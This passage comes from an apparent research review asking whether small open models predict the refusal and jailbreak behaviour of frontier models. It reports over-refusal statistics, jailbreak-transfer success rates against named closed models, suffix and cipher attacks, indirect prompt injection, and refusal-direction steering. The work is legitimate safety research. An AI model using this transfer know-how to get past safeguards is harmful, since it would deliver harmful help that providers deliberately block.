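When Arena counted a request as a success if the model complied in any of the five runs, the average success rate rose to 28.8% and MiniMax's to 68.3%. If all requests had been equally likely to succeed on MiniMax's model, five independent runs would have produced a rate of about 95%, so its chance of refusing must vary widely from request to request.

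Agent runs that began with a tool call ended in compliance 26.9% of the time, compared with 2.1% for runs that began with a written reply. In 29.5% of cases, the model refused only after taking an action. A test that checked only the final message would count these cases as safe.

An open model that rarely complies with direct requests can still be insecure. Kimi K3.1 Pro had the second-lowest compliance rate in Arena's test, at 8.4%, but it complied with up to 99.4% of requests when FAR.AI supplied the start of its answers. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports attack success rates of 98% to 100% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro in every domain tested. The large differences between open models may nearly disappear under strong attacks that exploit access to the weights.

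The software that turns a model into an agent also affects refusal. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) simulated more than 50 services, such as Gmail and PayPal, and checked whether agents had actually carried out harmful actions in them. Agents built with toolkits from OpenAI and Google often acted first and refused afterwards. The team thinks this happens because the toolkits let a model call several tools at once, leaving it less opportunity to consider what each call will do. The same model could therefore seem safer or more dangerous depending on the software around it.

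### Over-refusal

Providers differ as much in how they treat harmless requests as in how they treat harmful ones. *RefusalBench* identified nine models that refused at least 95% of clearly dangerous biology prompts. Of these, Grok 4.20 refused only 3% of the harmless prompts, while Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 refused 91%.

The benchmark combines the two rates in a measure called Youden's J:

J = share of dangerous prompts refused − share of harmless prompts refused

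A model that perfectly separates dangerous biology prompts from harmless ones scores 1, and a model that refuses everything scores 0. Grok's score must be at least 0.92. Kimi K2.6's must be at most 0.09, so it was barely better at telling the two kinds of prompt apart than a program that refuses every request.

Good judgement on plain requests does not guarantee resistance to jailbreaks. Grok 4.20 had the lowest over-refusal of the nine models, but FAR.AI found many universal jailbreaks in both Grok versions it tested, 4.3 and 4.5. A model may refuse a dangerous request when it is stated openly and still comply when an attacker disguises it.

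### Open and closed models from the same developer

Comparing an open and a closed model from the same developer is the most direct way to test whether open models predict frontier systems, since the two are more likely to share training methods and policies. OpenAI has released two open models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. Two comparisons with its closed models give opposite results.

The ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, gave ten prompts to 17 open models and two closed ones, ten times each. The prompts asked for antisemitic content, weapons information and similar material. ADL's *The Safety Divide* gives these results for OpenAI's models:

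| Model | Overall score | Refused | Harmful content |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b (open) | 0.99 | nearly all | not listed |
| GPT-4o (closed) | 0.94 | 82% | 0% |
| GPT-5 (closed) | 0.75 | 69% | 26% |

The open model gets the highest safety score and the newest closed model the lowest, but the scoring rewards models for refusing. The overall score is a weighted average of the refusal rate, the share of replies without harmful content and the share without evasive phrases such as "for educational purposes only". A model that refused every request, harmful or not, would score a perfect 1. ADL acknowledges that rewarding refusal inflated the score of gpt-oss-20b, and it left the model out of most of its results.

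ADL also searched replies for words such as "weapon" and "racist" to identify harmful content, so a reply that explained why a stereotype is false could count as harmful. This would particularly affect GPT-5, which OpenAI trained to give partial or general answers where GPT-4o would refuse. ADL suggests that GPT-5's lower score may not mean its replies were worse. The comparison is good evidence that gpt-oss-20b refuses more often than GPT-5, but not that it is better at deciding what to refuse.

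Chen and colleagues describe gpt-oss-120b as substantially weaker than GPT-5.2 when the models acted as agents under attack in the same software. Direct attacks, in which the user asks for something harmful, succeeded against gpt-oss-120b 70.0% of the time. Indirect attacks, in which a third party hides instructions in material such as an email, succeeded 32.8% of the time. They used attacks that an automated system had refined, while ADL used simple prompts that an ordinary user might write. An open model can evidently refuse more than its closed relative in one setting and less in another.

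Pal's study contains a similar pair from Google, this time with a truly small model. Jailbreak templates succeeded about seven times as often on the open Gemma-2, with 2 billion parameters, as on the closed Gemini 2.5 Pro. Applying Gemma's shift in log-odds to Gemini's rate on plain requests gives a forecast of about 15%, which is still too high but much closer to the measured 9.4%.

Size may not explain the remaining difference, because Gemma-2 is also from an older generation and Pal ran it locally, while Gemini was hosted. ADL tested the later Gemma-3, which scored lowest of the open models in its test (0.57), but it did not test Gemini.

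For *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, OpenAI trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and it still performed worse than o3, one of the company's closed models. Testing for dangerous ability in this way makes sense for an open model because anyone can train away its refusals, so its refusal rate is weak evidence of the harm a determined attacker could do with it.

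## Do jailbreaks found on small models work on frontier models?

Some jailbreaks found on small models also work on, or "transfer" to, commercial systems. An attacker can therefore use a small model to develop attacks on a frontier system, even if the small model's refusal rate is a poor guide to the frontier system's. Optimised suffixes transferred in 2023 but rarely work on newer models. Attacks in ordinary language tend to transfer better, and the results differ greatly between providers.

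### The first transfers, in 2023

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, searched for jailbreak suffixes on Vicuna and Guanaco, open chat models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They then added these suffixes to 388 harmful requests and sent the requests to commercial models whose weights they could not access.

| Input | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
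|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Suffix from Vicuna | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| Suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| Any of four suffixes | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

In the last row, a request counts as a success if at least one of the four suffixes worked. PaLM-2, a Google model, also had eight chances to reply to each input, so its rates are not directly comparable with the other models'.

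Even then, the results depended on the target model. Adding Guanaco to the search made the suffix far more effective against Claude 1 but slightly less effective against GPT-4. Almost none of the attacks worked on Claude 2. Zou and colleagues suggest that the GPT models were more vulnerable because Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's replies.

The researchers also found that a longer search could make the attack less effective on commercial models. During the first half of a run, the suffix became more effective on both the practice models and the commercial ones. During the second half, it improved little on the practice models and became less effective on the commercial ones.

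### What later tests found

In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) later tested 13 open models and found that suffixes transferred inconsistently between them, often failing. Models trained on comparisons between better and worse replies were extremely hard to break, even with a suffix made specifically for them. Models trained only on example replies were highly vulnerable to suffixes, although they refused many requests without one. A transfer can therefore fail because the target is well trained rather than because it differs from the practice model.

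Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, provide further evidence that the target's training matters. They made attacks for 50 requests on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and tried them on several GPT models and two 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. The attacks were least effective on Meta's version, which had extensive safety training. They worked better on Hermes 3, which another developer had trained from the same base model without regard to safety, so the difference between the two versions cannot be due to size.

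Suffixes have also become less effective against commercial models. *TAO-Attack* (2026) reports that a suffix from the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna model worked on 82% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, but that success rates were low on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini models. *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tests jailbreaks that had succeeded on Qwen3-8B against two newer models that reason before answering, OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Optimised suffixes succeeded only 2.0% and 2.7% of the time, respectively, but the best of the seven methods succeeded 64.0% and 71.3% of the time. Attackers can therefore still use an 8-billion-parameter model to develop jailbreaks for much stronger models.

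A jailbreak that works on a small model can fail on a larger model from the same family. In *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026), a suffix made on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model worked for 10 of 22 requests on that model but for none of the 22 on the 9-billion-parameter version. With so few requests, the true success rate on the larger model could still be as high as about 13%.

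Other attacks have transferred to larger models. In *JailBound*, Wu and colleagues reused prompts from the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on other models. The prompts' average success rate was 56.5% on the 32-billion-parameter version and 35.5% to 49.8% on the four smaller versions. They were least effective on the closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic, with Gemini models in between.

### Similar models share weaknesses

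Angell and colleagues tried to predict which jailbreaks would transfer. They tested 20 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They combined 313 harmful requests with 33 known jailbreak methods to make 10,329 inputs, and collected ten replies to each input from every model, about 2.1 million in total.

GPT-4o mini scored each reply from 0 to 1 using StrongREJECT's instructions. The strength of a jailbreak on a given model is its average score:

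strength = (score₁ + score₂ + … + score₁₀) ÷ 10

The team measured success separately, as the highest of the ten scores. A jailbreak that gets nine refusals and one fully harmful answer has a strength of 0.1 and a success score of 1.

To compare the models themselves, the team used 10,000 harmless prompts, so that the measure would not depend on refusal. A model represents each prompt internally as a long list of numbers. The researchers recorded these numbers four fifths of the way through each model's layers and found the 100 other prompts with the closest representations. They then checked how far two models agreed about which prompts were neighbours:

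similarity = neighbour links found in both models ÷ neighbour links found in either model

If two models share 44 of each prompt's 100 neighbours, their similarity is 0.28, because 44 of the 156 distinct links per prompt are shared. Values above 0.5 were rare.

Last, the researchers tested how well a jailbreak's strength on one model (the source) predicted its success on another (the target). They measured transfer as the probability that an input that succeeded on the target was stronger on the source than an input that failed on the target. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect prediction.

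No pair of highly similar models had weak transfer, but some dissimilar pairs had strong transfer, so high similarity seems to be enough for good prediction but not required. Among models with at least 14 billion parameters, the relation was tighter, and transfer rose fairly steadily with similarity. Angell and colleagues take this as a sign that the pattern strengthens as models grow. But only six of the 20 models are that large, which gives 15 pairs, and three of the six are closely related Llama models with 70 billion parameters.

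The measure also has two limitations for predicting frontier behaviour. It compares only how attacks rank by success rate, so it could be close to 1 even if every attack worked far less often on the target. The team also averaged the results for both directions within each pair, so the published relation cannot show whether attacks transfer less well from small models to large ones than from large to small.

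A further experiment suggests that similarity causes transfer. Using three pairs of models from different families, the researchers trained one model in each pair to imitate the other's answers to harmless instructions. In one pair, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, equivalent to sharing about 59 neighbours per prompt instead of 44. In all three pairs, jailbreaks that were strong on the imitator then transferred better to the model it had imitated. This fits the suggestion that Vicuna was a good practice target for GPT models because it had learned from ChatGPT.

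All 20 models were open, and GPT-4o mini was only the judge, so the experiment did not test transfer to a closed system. Outsiders cannot calculate the similarity between a small model and a closed one this way, because they cannot see the closed model's internal activity.

### Attacks that fit their source too closely

In *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that optimised attacks often fail to transfer because they overfit the source model, exploiting details of its weights that other models do not share.

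The researchers asked a model about the intent of a harmful request, then removed each token in turn and gave it a share of the total importance based on how much the model's prediction changed. In one example, an optimised suffix accounted for 63% of the importance on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, so the harmful words had little influence. On the 13-billion-parameter version, the suffix accounted for only 35%, and the harmful words regained some influence. The suffix was fragile even on the 7-billion-parameter model it was optimised on, where swapping its two halves reduced its share from 63% to 40%.

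The table shows how well attacks developed on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model transferred. The rewritten prompts came from a method that uses a language model to rephrase a request until it works.

| Target | Optimised suffix | Rewritten prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 1.4% | 56.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.7% | 67.3% |
| Vicuna-13B | 92.3% | 79.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 96.1% | 81.8% |
| GPT-4 | 27.2% | 85.6% |
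| o1-preview | 43.3% | 72.1% |

These rates overstate how often the models gave harmful help, because the researchers checked only for refusal phrases. When GPT-3.5 rated the harmfulness of replies from 1 to 5, o1-preview's replies to prompts with the suffixes averaged 1.53. The rates also depend heavily on which requests are tested. The suffixes' success rate on GPT-4 was 87.0% on a second set of 100 requests, compared with 27.2% on the first.

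Overfitting can explain why the suffixes almost never worked on Llama-2-13B, but it does not easily explain their success rates above 90% on Vicuna and Mistral. Those two models may have weaker safety training, so even overfitted suffixes work on them.

Lin and colleagues also designed an attack that doesn't depend on one model's weights. When they generated it with BERT-Large, an older and much smaller model, it succeeded on 97.7% of requests to GPT-4, counting any reply without a known refusal phrase as a success. The rate fell to 63.6% when GPT-4 also had to classify the reply as harmful. The attack usually made several attempts on each request, so this is a more generous test than sending one finished prompt to a new model.

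Overfitting would also explain why Zou and colleagues' suffixes became less effective on commercial models late in the search. Wu and colleagues found something similar in *JailBound*, where their search produced two sets of prompts. The set they considered more prone to overfitting succeeded 31.5% of the time on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, compared with 52.3% for the other set. *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, however, describes suffixes as inherently transferable, even when the search uses only one model and one request.

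The similarity and overfitting accounts are compatible. Angell and colleagues based their main result on a fixed collection of jailbreaks not tailored to each source model. If such a jailbreak works on one model, it probably exploits a weakness that similar models share. A search aimed at a single model can find either a shared weakness or a quirk of that model, and the success rate on that model alone does not distinguish the two.

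### From a large open model to closed ones

A large, well-defended open model may be better for developing jailbreaks than a small one. In *ContextualJailbreak*, Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues (2026) developed conversational attacks on four open models, then tried the attacks that worked on each model against the other three. They counted an attack as successful if the reply scored at least 4 on a harm scale from 0 to 5, where 4 means a nearly complete harmful answer.

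| Attacks found on | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b | Llama-3.1-70B | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | – | 16% | 64% | 2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 82% | – | 70% | 24% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 92% | 8% | – | 6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 70% | 72% | 46% | – |

Attacks found on the three smaller models rarely worked on gpt-oss-120b, while attacks found on gpt-oss-120b worked on the other models about half the time or more. The same 8-billion-parameter model wrote all the attacks, so the attacker's ability does not explain the difference.

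Size does not fully explain it either. Attacks from Qwen3-8B worked four times as often on the 70-billion-parameter Llama model as on the much smaller gpt-oss-20b. The pattern makes more sense if attacks transfer easily from well-defended models to weakly defended ones, but not the other way. Of the three smaller models, gpt-oss-20b was the best source of attacks on gpt-oss-120b, which fits the idea that related models share weaknesses.

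The researchers then took 40 attacks that had received the maximum score on gpt-oss-120b and sent them unchanged to five closed models.

| Closed model | Score of 4 or 5 | Score of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 90.0% | 27.5% |
| GPT-5 | 70.0% | 17.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.0% | 22.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.5% | 7.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.0% | 5.0% |

The gap between providers is too large to be due to chance. With 40 attacks, a measured rate of 70% is compatible with a true rate of roughly 55% to 82%, and 17.5% with roughly 9% to 32%. GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI, but the attacks worked as well on Google's model as on GPT-5, so a shared developer cannot be the main reason the attacks transfer.

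Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues attribute the lower rates on the Claude models to Anthropic's safety training. That may be right, but separate filters on Anthropic's service could also have contributed. The larger Claude model was no more resistant than the smaller one.

The exact rates are uncertain because the judge was gpt-oss-120b, the model on which the team had found the attacks, and no human checked its verdicts. The team also selected the attacks that had worked best on that model, so a typical attack would probably transfer less often. They did not test attacks from the smaller open models on the closed ones. Those attacks had low success rates on gpt-oss-120b, which suggests they would do worse on the closed models, but the results for Qwen3-8B jailbreaks on o4-mini show that some attacks from small models can still work.

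### Small models as early detectors

Defenders can also use transfer. If jailbreaks aimed at large models tend to affect small ones too, a provider can give each incoming prompt to a small model first and check whether its replies are harmful. The user never sees these replies.

In *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026) studied this idea using six small models with 125 million to 1 billion parameters. They generated 30,000 jailbreak prompts against three open models with 14 to 72 billion parameters and collected more than 4 million replies from the small models.

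The jailbreaks did not transfer reliably, but a detector can work without reliable transfer. Almost none of the small models' replies to ordinary prompts were unsafe, while jailbreaks often produced a noticeable share of unsafe replies. The detector therefore collects 20 draft replies, checks them with an 8-billion-parameter safety classifier, and blocks the prompt if more than 15% of them (at least four) count as warning signs.

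A detector built on a 125-million-parameter model gave its classifier draft replies as well as the prompt. This cut the rate of missed jailbreaks by an average of 32.4% compared with the same classifier reading only the prompt. The reduction was 57% for optimised suffixes but only 7.7% for templates evolved by a genetic algorithm.

The detector also missed fewer jailbreaks on average than the classifier did when it was given the large model's finished answer. That advantage varied so much between attacks and target models that the detector probably did worse in some cases. But it took 97% less time to catch attacks on the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, because the large model did not have to generate an answer first.

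The detector allowed 98% of harmless prompts, about the same as the classifier alone. The prompts were ordinary writing, reasoning and knowledge tasks, so the result does not show how often the detector would block harmless requests that look dangerous. The team also did not test the detector on attacks against a frontier system.

Attackers could adapt to such a detector, although Cai and colleagues argue that this would be difficult because the small and large models divide text into tokens differently. But an attacker would only need to keep the small model's reply from looking harmful, not to control it. A request in a cipher might do this if the small model cannot decode it and the large model can.

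### What a success or a failure proves

If a jailbreak found on a small model gets real harmful help from a frontier system, the frontier system has a weakness. This is true however small the original model was, and even if the attack works for different reasons on the two models. If the jailbreak fails, that proves only that this attack did not work on this version of the system.

A simple calculation shows how little one failure should change our estimate. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a system is vulnerable to some cheap attack. If it is, a jailbreak borrowed from a small model has a 10% chance of working, and if it isn't, the jailbreak never works. After one failure, the probability that the system is vulnerable is:

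P(vulnerable | failure) = (0.8 × 0.9) ÷ (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2) ≈ 0.78

The failure lowers the estimate only from 80% to 78%, while a success would have raised it to 100%. Ten independent failures would lower it to about 58%. But ten attacks found on the same small model are unlikely to be independent, since they may all overfit that model in similar ways.

When one attack developed on a small model fails on a frontier model, another may still work. In the tests on o4-mini, 98% of the optimised suffixes from Qwen3-8B failed, but another method using the same small model succeeded 64% of the time. Zou and colleagues found that their suffixes hardly ever worked on Claude 2, but in one case they obtained a harmful reply from it by adding a harmless-looking first step.

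Some apparent successes may not be caused by the attack. Judging errors could account for all of a 2% transfer rate, and the target might have complied without the attack. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-5 complied with 26% of requests when they were paired with an attack image made on a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 24% without an attack. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, the image reduced compliance from 30% to 20%. The researchers attribute the poor transfer to the difference in size between the models, but they lacked the computing power to try a much larger source model.

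An attack's failure on one model is more informative when the same attack works on comparable models. The 40 attacks from gpt-oss-120b succeeded on most requests to GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, so their low success rate on the two Claude models is good evidence that the Claude models resist this type of attack better. It is much weaker evidence about how well they resist attacks developed against Claude itself.

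## Is refusal built the same way inside small and large models?

Refusal has a fairly simple internal structure in many open models, from under 2 billion parameters to 1 trillion, although it seems more spread out in the largest ones. Researchers study this by comparing the models' internal activity, because a jailbreak can work on both a small and a large model even if the two refuse for different reasons. Two models with the same mechanism can still have very different refusal rates.

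### Activations and the refusal direction

A model represents each token of text as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. Each layer of the model adjusts these numbers in turn.

A list of two numbers can give a position on a map. In the same way, a list of several thousand gives a position in a space with several thousand dimensions. If harmful requests tend to land in one region of that space and harmless requests in another, the refusal direction points from the harmless region to the harmful one:

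refusal direction = average activations on harmful requests − average activations on harmless requests

Suppose a model had only two activations, which averaged (5, 2) on harmful requests and (1, 2) on harmless ones. The difference, (4, 0), would be the refusal direction, so only the first number would separate the two kinds of request. A new request at (4, 7) would lie much farther along this direction than one at (1, 7).

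This subtraction shows only that the model represents the two sets of requests differently, perhaps because they cover different topics. To test whether the direction affects refusal, researchers strengthen or suppress activity along it and check whether the model's replies change.

### The single-direction account

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues ran this test on 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they averaged activations over 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They calculated a candidate direction at every layer and kept the one that controlled refusal best while changing other behavior least.

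Strengthening activity along this direction made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Suppressing the activity made the models answer harmful requests they had previously refused. Each model had its own direction, but the same calculation found one in every model, from smallest to largest.

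The strength of the effect varied much more. With the developers' default instructions in place, suppressing the direction led the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to give harmful answers to 79% of requests and the 72-billion-parameter one to 78%. For Llama 2, the rates were 23% at 7 billion parameters and 4% at 70 billion. Much of the gap between Qwen and Llama 2 arose because the default instructions affected Llama 2 far more. Models with the same kind of internal structure can therefore behave very differently.

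The direction may also help explain why optimised suffixes work. On the smallest Qwen model, one suffix sharply reduced activity along the refusal direction, while random text of the same length did not. But Arditi and colleagues examined only one suffix on one model. They also caution that their findings may not hold for larger or proprietary models, and that the direction might represent something like "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal.

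Later research suggests that models represent harm and refusal separately. *Minionese* (2026) describes work by Zhao and colleagues (2025), who found a harmfulness direction in the activations at the user's instruction and a refusal direction at the template markers that follow it. Some jailbreaks suppress refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful.

### Several directions, or a cone of them

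In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for directions that control refusal using an optimisation method instead of subtracting averages. They tested Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. In every model, they found sets of up to five directions that controlled refusal, and mixtures of the directions in a set also controlled it. These mixtures form a cone in activation space.

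Several refusal directions may belong to a single mechanism. The researchers found that suppressing one direction changed the activity along another in later layers, even though the two were at right angles and so seemed independent. They then searched for directions that could each be suppressed without changing the activity along the others anywhere in the network. Several of these still affected refusal, and in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model their effects added up, which suggests that they control partly separate mechanisms.

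The number of directions that control refusal may depend on model size. In the Qwen2.5 family, larger models supported cones with more dimensions. Wollschläger and colleagues suggest that this is because larger models have more room for distinct directions. The 14-billion-parameter model uses 5,120 numbers to represent each token, while the 1.5-billion-parameter model uses 1,536. If the trend continued to frontier scale, studying a small model would reveal only some of the directions that control refusal in a frontier model. But the evidence comes from a single family, and the largest model tested had 14 billion parameters.

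Models also refuse for reasons other than safety. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 categories of refusal, including refusals to help with crimes, answer vague questions and do things a language model cannot do, in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. It compared the categories' directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. In the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, the values were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some were close to 0.

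Strengthening any of these directions still had almost the same effect. The models refused more requests, both harmful and harmless, in similar proportions. The choice of direction mainly changed the style of the refusal, such as whether the model cited a policy or asked for missing information. When Joad and colleagues broke the activations down into simpler features, they found a core shared by many kinds of refusal and a larger number of specialised features. A single direction can therefore control refusal without being the whole mechanism.

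*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) also reports that the direction for refusing because the model lacks knowledge was closely aligned with the direction for refusing on safety grounds. This held in three model families and in two newer models, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B.

### Moving a direction from one model to another

If a small and a large model organise refusal in the same way, a direction found in one should also work in the other. A direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behavior is called a steering vector. They cannot simply copy it between models of different sizes, because the models' lists of activations have different lengths. They first need a map between the two sets of activations, such as:

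large model's activations ≈ W × small model's activations + b

W is a table of numbers that converts one list into the other, and b is a fixed adjustment. If a converted steering vector has the same effect in the large model, the two models probably share some internal structure.

Oozeer and colleagues (2025) moved steering vectors from a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters to a Qwen model with 1.5 billion and a Llama model with 3 billion. *Position* (Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, 2025), which shares an author with that study, summarises the results. The clearest result involved a backdoor, a hidden trigger that researchers had trained into a model to make it misbehave. The transferred vector cut the trigger's success rate from nearly 100% to below 5%, about as well as a vector made in the larger model. Across seven behaviors, including refusal, transferred vectors typically performed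 within 5% to 10% of the larger models' own vectors.

Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, moved vectors for seven behaviors, again including refusal, from Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters to one with 8 billion. They gave the larger model questions with two possible answers and measured how likely it was to choose the answer that showed the behavior. In most cases, the transferred vectors had similar effects to the larger model's own vectors.

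This is weak evidence about refusing harmful requests. One of the refusal questions asked whether there is a God, and the answer counted as a refusal was that the model has no personal beliefs. Arditi and colleagues also cite earlier work in which a steering vector of this kind changed refusal on multiple-choice questions but not in longer replies.

In *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) moved a refusal vector from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model to the 9-billion-parameter version and had GPT-4.1 judge whether the replies to harmful requests were harmful. The transferred vector worked about as well as the larger model's own. However, they tested only 15 replies at each steering strength, so they could easily have missed a difference of 20 percentage points at any one strength.

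The type of map may matter too. Bello and colleagues succeeded with a simple map like the one above, but they note that Oozeer's team had mixed or negative results with such maps and mainly used a more flexible kind. Similarity between the models' representations of individual words may matter less. Lee and colleagues found that these representations matched poorly across the Gemma 2 family, yet the refusal vector still transferred between two of its models.

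The largest model steered in the Oozeer and Lee studies had 8 billion parameters. Lee's team also examined a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, but only to compare how it represents words. Upadhyay and colleagues, who want developers to release small companions to their frontier models, still cite both studies as evidence that safety methods developed on small models generalise to frontier scale.

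### A wider test, with uneven results

Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, extended the range of model sizes to 70 billion parameters. They measured how often a model proposed a harmful tool call, such as filtering out job candidates from poor neighbourhoods. This differs from the refusal rate, since a model can propose the call and still refuse in words.

The researchers estimated a direction associated with unsafe calls in a smaller model and converted it for a larger one from the same family. They compared its effect with that of a direction estimated in the larger model itself. The table shows how much each direction raised the share of unsafe replies, in percentage points.

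| Family and sizes | Direction from the smaller model | Larger model's own direction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 9 to 27 billion | 76.0 | 0.9 |
| Ministral 3, 8 to 14 billion | 3.6 | 7.4 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 to 70 billion | 27.5 | 76.8 |

The smaller model's direction worked far better than the larger model's own direction on Qwen and far worse on Llama. The two columns should be similar if the models shared a mechanism and the method measured it well. Part of the Llama gap may come from the settings, because the team applied the larger model's own direction at twice the strength.

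A control experiment raises a bigger doubt about the Llama result. When the researchers shuffled the labels that marked replies as safe or unsafe, the resulting direction raised the unsafe share on the 70-billion-parameter model by 46.5 points, more than the transferred direction did. The transferred direction may therefore have worked partly for reasons unrelated to the difference between safe and unsafe behavior. Still, random directions had almost no effect on the larger models, which suggests that the transferred direction captured something real.

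The measurements are also uncertain because language models judged every reply, with no human check. In an audit of 952 proposed calls from the large Llama model, two of the judges disagreed on 59%. When the team used the transferred direction to make this model safer, the estimated reduction in unsafe replies ranged from 12 to 39 points, depending on the judge.

Bonás and colleagues needed the larger model's activations to fit the map and its replies to choose the steering strength. Outsiders therefore cannot use this method on a closed model.

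### Models with hundreds of billions of parameters

Two studies examined refusal in much larger open models. Shi, Chen and Shen (2026), in *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?*, found that refusal in a 320-billion-parameter model still has a low-dimensional structure but is spread over more of the network. They also found that violence, sexual content and hate behave differently from other categories. Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin (2026), in *Not All Refusals Are Equal*, compared 24 models with 0.6 billion to 1 trillion parameters. They found that refusal is often spread widely across layers and differs between categories of harm, and that training and architecture matter more than size.

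These results show that, as in small models, a few directions capture much of the refusal behavior in at least some very large models. But a small model is a poor guide to where those directions are in a large one, and an average over all harmful requests can hide differences between categories.

### What a shared mechanism would tell us about a closed model

Even if a closed frontier model had the same refusal mechanism as a small open one, we could not work out its refusal rate from the small model's. Suppose that a model refuses whenever activity along its refusal direction exceeds a threshold:

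P(model refuses) = P(activity along the refusal direction > threshold)

In an invented example, this activity follows a bell curve across jailbroken requests. In the small model, the average is one standard deviation above the threshold, so about 16% of requests fall below it and get an answer. In the frontier model, stronger safety training raises the average to three standard deviations above the threshold, so only 0.13% get an answer. The models share a mechanism, but their compliance rates differ by a factor of more than 100.

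A shared mechanism would be more useful for predicting whether a change strengthens or weakens refusal than for predicting by how much, which researchers would still need to measure. If a type of training strengthened refusal in a small model by increasing activity along this direction, researchers would have reason to expect a similar effect in the large one. They would also have reason to test attacks that suppress this activity, beyond the existing evidence that similar models tend to share jailbreaks.

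Developers can look inside their own closed models, and some have published related results. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a linear probe, a simple detector trained to recognise harmful exchanges from a Claude model's activations. Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes trained on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks.

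These results show that a small detector can find information about harm in frontier models' activations, as it can in small open models. They do not show that frontier models use this information to decide whether to refuse. Kramár and colleagues found that existing kinds of probe trained on short inputs worked poorly on long ones, so a pattern measured on one kind of input may be unreliable on another, even within the same model.

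When a probe of this kind blocks a request in a deployed system, the model's refusal direction may have played no part.

Outsiders cannot check whether Claude, GPT or Gemini models have refusal directions like those in small open models, because finding them requires activations that the companies do not share. The developers could make the comparison using small and large models they trained in similar ways.

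## Which failures appear or grow as models become more capable?

More capable models can follow attacks that confuse smaller models, and they lose less accuracy when jailbroken. They also tend to be better at recognising tests, although this does not always make them refuse more. Results from small models can therefore understate what an attacker could get from a frontier model, even if the frontier model refuses more often.

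### Attacks that a small model cannot follow

A small model can look safe only because it cannot decode a request written in a cipher. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well three Claude models decoded exam questions written in ciphers. Opus 4.5 could decode four ciphers that the less capable Haiku 4.5 could not. Success at decoding and success at answering had a correlation of 0.79.

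Some attacks require the model to follow an argument. *Turning Logic Against Itself* (Sachdeva, Hazra and Gurevych, 2025) tested several published attacks with 150 harmful requests. One attack, which uses plausible but false reasoning, never succeeded on Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B or Phi-3-mini, but it succeeded on 73% of requests to GPT-4o. Another, which replaces the request with a set of clues, never succeeded on Llama-3.1-8B but succeeded on 52% of requests to GPT-4o. Plain requests succeeded no more than 2% of the time on any of these models, so testing with plain requests alone would not have revealed the difference. The success rates do not show whether the small models were confused by the attacks or recognised the harm and refused.

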